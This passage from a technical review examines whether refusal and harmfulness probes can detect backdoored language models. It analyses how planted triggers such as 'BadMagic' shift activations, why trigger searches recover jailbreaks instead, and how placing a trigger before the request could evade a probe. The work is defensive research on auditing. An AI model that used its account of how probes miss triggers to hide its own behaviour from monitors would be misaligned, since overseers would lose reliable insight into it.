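$$\cos\angle(b, R_k) = \lVert R_k^\top b \rVert$$

which for $k = 1$ is the ordinary cosine similarity without its sign. The averages over the edited layers are:

| Triggered behavior | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, four directions | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, four directions |
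|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Inserts a key into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Squared similarities add up across perpendicular directions, so they give a rough estimate of each direction's share of the overlap. The main direction's share for the insult backdoor is only about 8% in Gemma and 24% in Qwen, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that most of the overlap lies outside the main refusal direction. The same calculation supports their conclusion for the code backdoor, but not for the backdoor that causes refusals, where the main direction's share is about 60% to 70%.

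If activations filled the space evenly, a backdoor direction unrelated to refusal would be about twice as similar to four refusal directions as to one. The similarities roughly double for the code backdoor and for the insult backdoor in Qwen, so those increases are weak evidence of a special relationship with refusal. The insult backdoor's similarity in Gemma grows by a factor of 3.6, which is harder to attribute to chance.

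The effects on behavior are more convincing. Removing the insult backdoor's direction from Gemma increased the share of harmful responses to harmful requests by 14.0 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues protected the main refusal direction during the edit, the increase was 11.6 points. Protecting all four directions reduced it to 7.1, and correcting the remaining drift after each layer reduced it further, to 5.8. In this case, protecting the three additional directions preserved more of the model's safety than protecting the main one did.

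### What a probe on one refusal direction can miss

Kim and colleagues also tested whether their refusal directions affect behavior. In each model with the insult backdoor, they intervened at one middle layer, adding the directions on 128 harmful requests that the model had previously answered and ablating them on another 128 that it had refused. Each intervention had three controls, which changed the activations by the same amount along random directions perpendicular to the refusal subspace. The table shows how often the models refused.

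| Intervention | Gemma | Gemma controls | Qwen | Qwen controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, requests previously answered | 1.6% | | 0.8% | |
| Add the main refusal direction | 34.4% | 5.5–9.4% | 38.3% | 3.9–7.8% |
| None, requests previously refused | 95.3% | | 96.1% | |
| Ablate the main direction | 48.4% | 72.7–92.2% | 69.5% | 82.8–86.7% |
| Ablate the other three directions | 26.6% | 64.1–74.2% | 59.4% | 74.2–83.6% |
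| Ablate all four directions | 18.0% | 56.3–81.3% | 43.8% | 72.7–81.3% |

Adding the main direction raised refusal from 1.6% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 0.8% to 38.3% in Qwen, far more than the controls did. The direction clearly influences refusal, but the models still answered most of these harmful requests. With the direction ablated, Gemma still refused about half of the requests it had refused before, and Qwen still refused more than two thirds.

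These effects are weaker than those Arditi and colleagues reported, partly because they removed their direction throughout the model. After an intervention at one layer, later layers can write along the direction again, so the remaining refusals don't prove that refusal depends on other directions. Ablating the other three directions at the same layer, with the main one left in place, reduced refusal more than ablating the main one did, which is better evidence of that dependence. Some of the extra reduction occurs because ablating three directions disturbs the activations more, since the matching controls also had a larger effect. Relative to the average control, ablating the three directions lowered refusal by 44 percentage points in Gemma and 20 in Qwen, compared with 35 and 15 for the main direction.

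Joad and colleagues do not claim that the directions they steered and ablated mediate refusal. The same caution applies here, because even random changes to the activations reduced refusal.

For a probe, the geometry has a simple consequence. If a trigger moves the activation a distance $a$ along the backdoor direction $b$, the score along a refusal direction $\hat{r}$ changes by

$$\Delta s = a\,\hat{r}^\top b$$

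For the insult backdoor in Gemma, a probe on the main refusal direction would detect about 11% of the movement, compared with about 40% for a probe on all four directions. A trigger that suppresses refusal may affect the main direction more strongly than an insult trigger does. But if it works mainly through the other three, a probe on the main direction could show a normal tendency to refuse just before the model complies.

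An auditor can reduce this risk by training a small classifier on all four coordinates, using harmful requests that the model refused and ones that it answered. The length of the projection onto the subspace would be a poor substitute because it ignores sign, so it can't distinguish more refusal from less.

A probe that reads four refusal directions at one layer would also miss some changes that make a model stop refusing. The random controls left all four refusal coordinates at the chosen layer unchanged, yet one of them lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 95.3% to 56.3%. A probe at a later layer might still detect the effect.

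### Backdoored models with a normal-looking refusal direction

The ToxScreen benchmark of Hughes and colleagues includes the kind of trigger missing from that study. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, some comply with harmful requests, while others become negative in tone, label harmful prompts as safe, or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, references to a politician, and a slang style of writing.

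The refusal-suppressing backdoors vary a lot in quality. With the strongest one for each base model, compliance with harmful requests ranged from 22% to 82% with the trigger and from 0% to 45% without it. In Gemma-3-12B, compliance was 79% with the trigger and 45% without it, so the trigger has less refusal to suppress and the average drop in a refusal score would probably be smaller.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether poisoning changes the length $\lVert r \rVert$ of the refusal direction before normalization. They compared this length layer by layer in clean and backdoored versions of all six models. It was almost identical in the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. In the other three models, it was slightly lower in the middle layers of the backdoored version. The researchers concluded that the gap "seems unusable as a detector".

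This result is limited evidence against probes because the test doesn't show how the refusal score changes when the trigger appears. The size of the refusal direction reflects how a model separates harmful from harmless requests in general, and a backdoored model that refuses normally without its trigger probably separates them much as a clean model does. The result does show that an auditor can't declare a model clean by measuring the refusal direction once on ordinary prompts.

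Hughes and colleagues then used the refusal direction to guide a search for the trigger. GCG, an established automated method, adjusts a short string of tokens to make the model more likely to comply. The guided version also rewarded strings that weakened the refusal signal. It found strings that produced more compliance, but both versions recovered 0% of the planted triggers because they found general jailbreaks instead.

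The failure again arises because many strings can lower the refusal score, which makes a low score ambiguous. Hughes and colleagues also tried about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, one at a time, on each model. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with a refusal-suppressing backdoor, the median non-trigger token made the model comply with 53% of harmful prompts. In Qwen3-4B, 344 other tokens suppressed refusal more effectively than the planted trigger. An auditor should therefore compare the drop caused by a suspicious context with the drops caused by arbitrary text. If arbitrary text often suppresses refusal, the model is abnormal, but the auditor still doesn't know the trigger.

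A method based on curvature did better. It starts from the refusal score as a function of both the model's weights $\theta$ and the input $x$, and measures how strongly the two interact:

$$B(\theta, x) = \hat{r}^\top h(\theta, x), \qquad M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_0)}$$

The derivative of $B$ with respect to the weights measures how much each weight affects the refusal score, and $M$ measures how that effect changes with the input. The largest singular value of $M$, $\sigma_1$, measures the strength of this coupling between the weights and the input. The ratio $\rho$ compares $\sigma_1$ when a candidate string $c$ is present with $\sigma_1$ for the original input $x_0$. Hughes and colleagues suspected that a jailbreak only lowers the refusal score, while a planted trigger disconnects the score from the weights that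 normally produce it. If so, a trigger would have a ratio well below 1.

Combining the curvature score with the refusal score recovered 42% of planted triggers. Comparing this with the other searches' 0% somewhat overstates the curvature method's advantage, because it ranks a list of candidates and can succeed only if the trigger is on the list, while the other searches had to construct the trigger. Ranking tokens by how often they produced the attacker's behavior, without access to activations, put the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Curvature is most useful for filtering such a ranking, because most of the jailbreak strings had higher ratios than the planted triggers. The successful method still uses the refusal direction, because $B$ is the projection onto it.

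### Whether the two studies conflict

Kim and colleagues say their backdoor directions are highly correlated with directions that control refusal. But Hughes and colleagues write that a refusal-suppressing backdoor and the model's own direction for not refusing "seem to be unrelated". *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version of the benchmark, also reports that activation vectors related to backdoors consistently differ from those behind the same kinds of undesirable behavior without triggers.

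Most of the disagreement between the two studies comes from measuring different things. The size of the refusal direction is a property of the model, whereas Kim and colleagues measure the angle between that direction and the change a known trigger causes. A backdoored model could have a refusal direction of normal size and a trigger that moves activations far along it. The two studies also partly agree about the main direction. For the two backdoors whose output is not a refusal, Kim and colleagues found similarities of only 0.07 to 0.29 with the main refusal direction, which is close to unrelated. The larger overlap appears when they include the other three directions, which a comparison using one direction would miss.

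The backdoor that causes refusal has a similarity of 0.51 to 0.66 with the main refusal direction, so one might expect a backdoor that suppresses refusal to have a similar overlap with the opposite sign. Hughes and colleagues instead view the suppressing backdoor and the refusal direction as unrelated. A weak relationship could still produce a consistent drop in paired refusal scores if the trigger moves activations so far that even a small overlap changes the score. In Gemma, the insult trigger moved activations about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction at layer 30, which could measurably lower a refusal score even if the movement was mostly in other directions.

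Researchers could test this directly on the refusal-suppressing models in ToxScreen, whose triggers they know. They would measure how each trigger changes the activation at the last prompt token and how much of that change lies along one refusal direction or several. For now, an auditor has good reason to expect the refusal score to drop somewhat but can't reliably predict by how much, and a probe that uses several refusal directions is the safer choice.

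### Triggers that cause refusal

A trigger can also make a model refuse harmless requests, in which case the refusal score should rise. Kim and colleagues found that in Gemma, triggered refusals of harmless requests projected onto the refusal subspace as strongly as responses to harmful requests did. The two groups differed only along the backdoor direction, which an auditor can't calculate without knowing the trigger. To an auditor using only a refusal probe, a triggered refusal would therefore look like a proper refusal of a dangerous request.

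The overlap also makes these backdoors hard to remove without weakening ordinary refusal. They were the most resistant to Kim and colleagues' method, which left attack success rates of up to 6.5% in Gemma and 15.5% in Qwen. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to stop backdoors from forming during training by suppressing internal features that several backdoors share. They found triggered refusal harder to prevent than other behaviors, and suggest that it overlaps with the normal mechanisms for safety and following instructions.

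Another result from Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that a trigger affects a model's activations in a way that is separate from refusal. They took the difference in mean activations between triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor, then subtracted that direction in models with other backdoors. This reduced the success of a trigger that suppresses refusal by 79.8% and of a trigger that causes refusal by 77.0%. Subtracting a pure refusal direction should instead weaken triggered refusal but strengthen triggered compliance. However, the shared direction was a poor detector, with an average AUROC between 0.47 and 0.67 across six models.

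Triggered refusals can resemble ordinary ones, but an auditor can still find them by presenting harmless requests in many contexts and looking for a rise in the probe's score. The rise should stand out because a clean model rarely refuses harmless requests. The refusal is also visible in the answer. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) examines small models that learned such a backdoor by imitating a larger one, and finds that their refusals vary in wording. Some resemble ordinary safety refusals, while in others the model says that it doesn't understand the question or lacks the ability to answer it. In 14 of 60 reworded refusals from one group of these models, the model named the trigger itself as the problem. A probe built only from refusals of harmful requests could miss some of these refusals.

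Fitting the refusal direction on the suspect model carries a related risk. Kim and colleagues found that, with the original training data for their refusal backdoor, the model often gave the attacker's stock refusal to harmful requests even without the trigger. They added examples of ordinary safety refusals to separate the two behaviors. If a model was trained without such examples, a direction fitted on it could mix the backdoor's refusal with the model's own. An auditor can easily check for this by reading the refusals before using them as training examples, because identical wording across unrelated requests would be suspicious.

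A high refusal score before the answer doesn't guarantee that the whole answer will be safe. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that harmful output can follow an initial refusal.

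## Whether harmfulness recognition survives when refusal is disabled

A low refusal score doesn't distinguish a triggered poisoning tutorial from a cake recipe, but a harmfulness score could if it stays high for the tutorial after the model stops refusing. Most of the evidence that it does comes from models in which fine-tuning or weight editing disabled refusal on every input. The main contrary evidence comes from backdoored models, but it doesn't show whether those models stopped recognizing harm or only stopped refusing.

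### Models fine-tuned until they comply

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had "minimal impact" on the models' internal judgment of harmfulness. (A forum summary of the work says that the fine-tuned models still viewed harmful instructions as "harmless". That contradicts the paper's abstract and must be a slip.)

The researchers then built a classifier called Latent Guard, which labels a request by whether its activation clusters with those of known harmful or known harmless requests. They tested it on persuasion prompts, which had jailbroken Qwen2 by arguing that it should help. Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. All of these prompts were harmful, so the figures are detection rates and don't measure false alarms. On a test set without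 jailbreaks, Llorente-Saguer found the opposite ranking. At a 1% false positive rate, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%. Reading harmfulness from activations seems to have an advantage mainly when the wording disguises the request.

Cao and colleagues weakened refusal with innocuous training data and found that the original models' probes could still recognize harmful requests. With each probe and its threshold unchanged, accuracy at the last instruction token was at least 97.7% in all 138 fine-tuned models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last prompt token, however, probes using the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal.

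The table below illustrates the difference with three requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the score before and after fine-tuning, where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones.

| Harmful request | Last instruction token | Last prompt token | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complies |
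| Steal personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refuses |
| Grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declines with a warning |

A harmfulness signal can survive and still be a poor basis for detection. Even in the original models, the threshold at the last instruction token flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from sources the probe had not seen. The threshold at the last prompt token flagged 97% to 99%, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful.

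Results are more mixed when models are trained on harmful examples, which is closer to what an attacker would do. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, and refusal fell from above 90% to at most 6%. They too kept the original probe, which, according to Cao and colleagues, reads the last prompt token. Its AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995 over 72 measurements, so it still mostly ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. But accuracy at the original threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72, because fine-tuning had shifted the scores past the threshold.

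If an ordinary fine-tune shifts the probe's scores, the auditor can choose a new threshold. If a trigger causes a similar shift, the auditor can't correct for it this way, because they would have to set the threshold on untriggered requests, where the shift doesn't occur. The probe could then score every harmful triggered request above every harmless one and still flag none of the harmful ones.

Lee and colleagues' explanation for why the ranking survives is that models learn the distinction mostly in pretraining, so an attack on safety training is unlikely to erase it. Base models without safety training separated the same prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, almost as well as the chat models made from them, at 0.946 to 0.976. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.834 to 0.846, so some of what these probes detect may be only topic and vocabulary. That part should be especially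 durable, because a model can't write a tutorial on poisoning without representing that the request is about poison, but it has less need to represent that poisoning someone is harmful.

How well a probe can still detect harmfulness also depends on how the attacker removes refusal. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng et al., 2024) compared two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each using ten training examples. One trained the model on harmful instructions paired with compliant answers, while the other gave it a new identity and taught it to begin its answers by introducing itself. GPT-4 rated the resulting models about equally harmful, at roughly 4.5 out of 5, compared with about 1 for the original model. A difference-of-means probe at the last prompt token lost much of its accuracy above layer 19 in the model trained on harmful instructions, but after the identity attack it worked almost as well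 as in the original model.

### Models with refusal edited out

Abliterated models, in which the weight edit of Arditi and colleagues disables refusal, can be used to test whether harmfulness recognition survives, without further training. Llorente-Saguer fitted harmfulness directions on abliterated models from four families and on the corresponding chat models. When the directions were optimized for ranking, AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between the abliterated and chat models.

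This close match in AUROC doesn't extend to low false positive rates. With the simpler difference of means, Llorente-Saguer's figures imply that the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 64% to 51% in Qwen2.5, from 83% to 70% in Llama-3.2 and by about 4 points in the other two families. Some of this may be noise, because the threshold depends on only seven or eight false alarms among 750 harmless test requests. Still, the TPR fell in all four families, and an auditor who saw only the AUROC would miss this.

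*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), an earlier paper by Llorente-Saguer, reports a similar match, with differences of at most 0.002 in one model family and 0.005 in another. It measures how far a prompt's activation deviates in angle from a reference for normal prompts. In the later paper, which strips the final punctuation from all prompts, a version of this method stayed below an AUROC of 0.78 on every model, so the earlier result adds little support.

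The choice of tokens explains much of why detection survives abliteration. Llorente-Saguer's comparison max-pools over the tokens of the bare prompt, without a chat template, so it includes no last prompt token. In a separate test on the chat models, removing the refusal direction left at least 99% of the length of the harmfulness vector obtained this way, so the removal can't be expected to destroy that signal. The same removal considerably reduced accuracy for last-token pooling, so the abliteration result supports reading harmfulness from the request's own tokens rather than from the last prompt token.

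### Why a trigger is a different test

These experiments all compare two sets of weights on the same input. Fine-tuning or abliteration weakens refusal regardless of the prompt, whereas testing a backdoor requires comparing two inputs to the same weights, one with the trigger and one without. Persuasion prompts come closer to this because they change only the input, but nobody trained Qwen2 to respond to them.

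Backdoor training gives some reason to expect that harmfulness recognition survives. The attacker wants the model to refuse harmful requests when the trigger is absent, so the model still needs some way to recognize them. Harmfulness remained readable even in the models of Zhao and colleagues, which were trained to comply with everything and so had no need to recognize it.

But the attacker also trains the model on triggered requests, and that training rewards any change that produces compliance, whether it weakens the harm signal or breaks its link to refusal. *HARC* reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to answer, so input alone can weaken the harm signal. Evidence from models without a trigger can't show which of the two changes a backdoored model has learned.

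### Triggered requests that come to resemble harmless ones

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, examined the internals of models with triggers that suppress refusal. They implanted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using BadNet (trigger "BadMagic"), VPI ("Discussing OpenAI") and SleeperAgent ("Current year: 2024"). They used 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, split evenly between training and testing, and another 100 instructions as harmless examples.

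The backdoors worked only moderately well. The table gives the attack success rate on the 50 test requests for three placements of the trigger.

| Model | Backdoor | Trigger before the request | Trigger in the middle | Trigger after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | BadNet | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | VPI | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | SleeperAgent | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BadNet | 50% | 34% | 46% |
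| Qwen2.5-7B | VPI | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SleeperAgent | 58% | 34% | 48% |

Li and colleagues then compared activations for harmless requests, harmful requests without a trigger, and the 50 harmful test requests with a trigger. They grouped the activations with K-means and calculated average cosine similarities. In layer 1 of Llama-2, activations for harmful requests were similar with and without the trigger, and both groups were far from the harmless requests. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved toward the harmless ones and away from the untriggered harmful ones. In layer 31 (the second-to-last, if counting starts at 1), the triggered requests were more similar to harmless requests than to untriggered harmful ones.

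The researchers conclude that the trigger makes the model process harmful requests as benign. If that is right, a harmfulness probe would fail on the requests it is supposed to catch.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Even the most successful backdoor failed on 15 of the 50 test requests, and the average similarity includes both failures and successes, so it's unclear whether requests that the model answered moved further than those it still refused. The success rates cover only prompts with a trigger or a piece of one, so they don't show how often the backdoored models complied when a prompt contained neither. The paper also describes the same half of the harmful requests as test data in its setup and as training data in its results. If the models were trained on the test requests, part of the shift could be memorization of them.

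A later result in the same paper suggests that the trigger doesn't destroy the information about harm. Li and colleagues damped the weights of neurons whose activity changed when the trigger was present, about 0.1% of neurons. Triggered requests then moved back toward the harmful cluster in the final layers. But this can't show whether harm was readable while the backdoor was active, because the damping covered every layer and may have restored recognition as well as refusal.

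### Lost recognition or lost refusal

Li and colleagues do not state which token position they read, and how to interpret their result depends on the position. Zhao and colleagues found that accepted harmful requests lie closer to accepted harmless ones at the last prompt token in models without a backdoor. A trigger that suppressed refusal but left recognition intact should therefore produce the same shift there. A similar shift at the last instruction token, or in an average over the request's tokens, would be much stronger evidence that the trigger had weakened recognition.

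The layer 1 result is weak evidence about which token positions the activations came from. With a chat template, the last prompt token is the same in every prompt, and by layer 1 the model has had little opportunity to add information about the request to it. A wide gap between harmful and harmless requests that early is easier to explain if the activations included some from the user's own words. The evidence is weak because a clustering plot can make a small difference look large, and the researchers may not have used a template.

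There is a further difficulty even if the position was favorable. The similarity between whole activations combines every feature that the model represents, and neither K-means nor cosine similarity isolates harmfulness or refusal. Suppose that an activation has only three coordinates, for general features of text, harmfulness and refusal:

$$h_{\text{harmless}} = (10, 0, 0), \qquad h_{\text{refused}} = (10, 1, 2), \qquad h_{\text{triggered}} = (10, 1, 0)$$

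The trigger has removed refusal here and left harmfulness at its full value. Yet the triggered activation is closer to the harmless activation than to the refused one, both in cosine similarity (0.995 versus 0.981) and in Euclidean distance (1 versus 2). By both measures that Li and colleagues used, the harmful request would appear to have become more like a harmless one, but a harmfulness probe would easily detect it.

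The same thing happens in real activations, which have thousands of coordinates. In Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models with weakened refusal, activations at the last instruction token moved by a median of about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the separation along the probe's direction stayed the same. Li and colleagues' measurements also lack harmless requests with the trigger added, which would show how much of the movement comes from the trigger's own words.

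The finding is therefore consistent with the model losing all of its ability to recognize harmfulness, or none of it. It does show that a trigger that suppresses refusal can substantially change a model's activations from the middle layers onward, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the harmfulness direction is unaffected.

### What the position of the trigger guarantees

The architecture of these models settles part of the question without any experiment. Attention runs only backward, so the activation at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ depends on the tokens up to that position and on nothing later:

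$$h_{\ell,i} = F_\ell(t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

Let a request consist of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let a trigger $z_1, \dots, z_m$ follow it. For every token of the request and every layer,

$$h_{\ell,i}(x, z) = h_{\ell,i}(x) \qquad \text{for } i \le n$$

Apart from rounding errors, the activations on the request are identical with and without the trigger, and so is any score calculated from them. Backdoor training cannot change this, because it follows from the order of the tokens, not from the weights.

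When the trigger came after the request, the SleeperAgent backdoor succeeded on 64% of the test requests in Llama-2 and 48% in Qwen2.5, even though the activations on the requests themselves were exactly what they would have been without the trigger. It follows, though Li and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, that any information about harm in those activations was still there when the model complied. The trigger must have acted at its own tokens or at the template's closing tokens, perhaps by interfering with the transfer of information between positions. Leong and colleagues traced that transfer in an ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that information about harmful words reached the first closing token at about layer 10 and the last prompt token at about layer 14, and only then turned into a refusal signal.

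A trigger placed before the request, however, can change the activations of the whole request, because every token in the request can attend to it. Examples are a year or country in the system prompt and the trigger that Zhang and colleagues plant in the model's own earlier answer. A trigger in the middle of a request can affect only the tokens that come after it. The effect on a probe depends on how the probe combines the tokens' activations.

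| Reading | Trigger before the request | Trigger after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Request's own final token | Can change | Cannot change |
| Last instruction token | Can change | Can change, because it is now the trigger's final token |
| Last prompt token | Can change | Can change |
| Average score over the user's tokens | Can change | Changes only through the trigger's tokens |
| Highest score of any user token | Can change | Cannot fall |

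The second row describes a case where reading harmfulness at the last instruction token can mislead. If the user's text ends with a trigger, the probe reads the trigger's final token instead of the end of the request. The model can still attend to the whole request from that token, but training may have taught it to do something else there.

Even an innocent ending can change the score. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines harm directions across 75 pretraining runs and measures how much of the variation in their scores the final token of the instruction explains:

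$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_k n_k (\bar{s}_k - \bar{s})^2}{\sum_j (s_j - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$, $\bar{s}$ is the average over all prompts, and $\bar{s}_k$ is the average over the $n_k$ prompts that end in token $k$. In 71 of the 75 runs, the final token accounted for the scores. A drop in score after someone appends "BadMagic" could therefore be unrelated to harm or the backdoor. A fair comparison would need an ordinary phrase that ends in the same token.

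Averaging over tokens limits the damage. If the request's tokens have an average score of $\bar{s}_x$ and the trigger's tokens have an average of $\bar{s}_z$, the combined score is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{n\,\bar{s}_x + m\,\bar{s}_z}{n + m}$$

If a 20-token request has an average score of 1, on a scale where harmless text scores 0, adding a four-token trigger that scores 0 lowers the average only to 0.83. To bring it down to 0.5, the trigger's tokens would have to average −2, far below ordinary harmless text. But an attacker could get the same reduction with 20 tokens of harmless padding, so averaging protects less against longer triggers. The average does seem to keep separating harmful from harmless requests when refusal weakens. Cao and colleagues tested probes on the mean activation over the request, and it kept between 90% and 102% of its original separation across their fine-tuned models.

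Taking the highest score of any token gives the strongest guarantee against a trigger at the end, since adding tokens can't lower a maximum. Llorente-Saguer's max-pooling doesn't share this guarantee, because it takes the maximum in each dimension before projecting onto the direction $w$. If the trigger increases the pooled value in dimension $d$ by $\Delta_d \ge 0$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s = \sum_d w_d\,\Delta_d$$

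which is negative when the increases fall mainly in dimensions with negative weights. To keep the guarantee, the detector has to score every token first and take the maximum of the scores. This has its own cost, because long harmless texts offer more chances for one token to score high. Zhao and colleagues also found that only the last instruction token grouped consistently by harmfulness, so a direction fitted there may work poorly at other tokens.

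A trigger that comes after a request cannot lower the probe's scores at the request's own tokens, but this holds only for a fixed set of weights. Backdoor training may already have damaged the harmfulness signal on every input. An auditor can check for this without knowing the trigger, by testing whether the probe gives high scores at those tokens for ordinary harmful requests in the suspect model.

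An attacker who knows about the probe would put the trigger before the request. To counter this, a monitor could run the user's latest message through the model again without the system prompt or earlier conversation, so that a trigger in the removed text wouldn't affect the probe's reading. This requires another pass through the model, and the monitor would miss requests that are harmful only in light of the removed text. It also wouldn't help when the trigger is at the start of the latest message.

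### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured both directions at both token positions in a backdoored model, with and without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues compared triggered and untriggered conversations, but only along the refusal direction and at the final token. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on backdoors, describes linear probes at every layer of backdoored language models. Those probes also used only the final token, and they were trained to detect an active trigger, not harmfulness or refusal. Cao and colleagues measured the harmfulness direction only at the last instruction token and the refusal direction only at the last prompt token, in models without a trigger.

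When the trigger follows the request, the harmfulness signal on the request's tokens must survive. When the trigger precedes the request, the signal probably survives, because harmfulness recognition withstands fine-tuning and abliteration well, but nobody has tested this directly.

The refusal-suppressing models in ToxScreen would suit this test too. An experimenter would take harmful and harmless requests of similar topic and length and prepare each in three versions: plain, with the trigger, and with a decoy phrase that matches the trigger's length and final token. Each trigger and decoy would appear once before the request and once after it. The TrojAI researchers used a similar control, a false trigger containing only the last word of the real one.

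The experimenter would fit both directions on plain requests in the backdoored model, contrasting harmful with harmless requests to get the harmfulness direction and refused with answered harmful requests to get the refusal direction. Fitting each direction at both the last instruction token and the last prompt token gives four readings, which separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of the token position. When the trigger comes last, the experimenter would also need a reading at the final token of the request itself.

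For each reading, the main quantity is the change in the separation between harmful and harmless requests:

$$C = \big[s(\text{harmful, trigger}) - s(\text{harmful, decoy})\big] - \big[s(\text{harmless, trigger}) - s(\text{harmless, decoy})\big]$$

The second bracket removes any shift that the trigger causes equally in all requests. The experimenter should also report the first bracket separately, because a uniform shift would still push scores past a fixed threshold, as happened with Lee and colleagues' probe. The two most important readings have four possible combinations of results.

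| Harmfulness at the last instruction token | Refusal at the last prompt token | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Falls | The model recognizes the harm but no longer refuses, and a harmfulness probe can catch it |
| Falls | Falls | The trigger weakens recognition too, and both readings resemble those of a harmless request |
| Stays high | Stays high | The trigger acts through something that the refusal probe doesn't read, such as another refusal direction |
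| Falls | Stays high | The trigger hides the harm, and compliance doesn't depend on this refusal direction |

The other two readings would help explain Li and colleagues' result. If the contrast between harmful and harmless requests shrank at the last prompt token but not at the last instruction token, the loss of refusal would be enough to explain the shift they saw.

The experimenter should also analyze the triggered requests that the model answered separately from those it still refused. Even ToxScreen's strongest refusal-suppressing backdoors work only part of the time, so most of the models would produce plenty of examples of both. If the harmfulness score fell equally in the two groups, the drop would be a side effect of the trigger and could not by itself explain why the model complied.

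## Reading harmfulness while the answer is being written

A trigger that comes before a request can change every activation on the request, so a probe that reads only the prompt may miss the harm. But the model still has to write the harmful answer, so a monitor can also read the activations on the answer's tokens. *HARC*, by Chua, Wu and colleagues, tracks the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt into the answer. It studies jailbreaks of ordinary models, so applying its findings to backdoors is an inference.

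### How jailbreaks shift the prompt-side readings

Chua and colleagues extracted the two prompt-side directions at the usual positions, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and are close to perpendicular by layer 27 of 32, so an auditor who placed both probes at layer 12 would measure almost the same signal twice. Qwen-2.5-7B has no similar peak in alignment, and the cosine similarity between its directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers.

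The researchers then projected successful jailbreak prompts from three classes onto both directions. The table gives the results for layer 27 of Llama, along with the harmfulness reading while the model writes its answer.

| Jailbreak class | Harmfulness, prompt | Refusal, prompt | Harmfulness, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing (DAN) | High | Suppressed | Strong |
| Semantic rewriting (PAIR) | Below harmless prompts | Raised | Strong |
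| Code obfuscation (CodeAttack) | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Moderate |

The paper says in one place that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but in its own results, semantic rewriting raises the refusal score and the model still complies. The classes are also less distinct in Qwen, where persona framing and semantic rewriting each produce moderate to high scores along both directions.

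The harmfulness signal that probes read from a prompt can weaken without an elaborate attack. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording without changing their intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. At a 1% false positive rate, two activation probes and a reimplementation of Latent Guard caught only 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that the model answered, but 66% to 71% of those it refused. Their AUROC on the indirect requests was still 0.83 to 0.92. Most of the answers were harmful, so the model was not simply responding to milder requests.

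Someone who knows a working trigger can get the model to comply with a blunt request, but the same three monitors flagged 87% to 99% of Karne's blunt requests. That person could instead soften the request to avoid the probe and rely on the trigger for compliance. A monitor that also reads the answer might catch this.

### Directions from the first 32 answer tokens

For the response side, Chua and colleagues average the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of the answer:

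$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{t=1}^{32} h_t$$

They need three kinds of answer: benign answers to safe prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers. An aligned model rarely produces the last kind, so they ablate the prompt-side refusal direction to obtain them. If $B$, $R$ and $H$ are the average activations for benign answers, refusals and harmful answers, the two response-side directions are

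$$v_{\text{harm}} = \frac{H - B}{\lVert H - B \rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{ref}} = \frac{R - H}{\lVert R - H \rVert}$$

The second contrast uses harmful prompts on both sides, so that the direction reflects how the model answers and not what the user asked.

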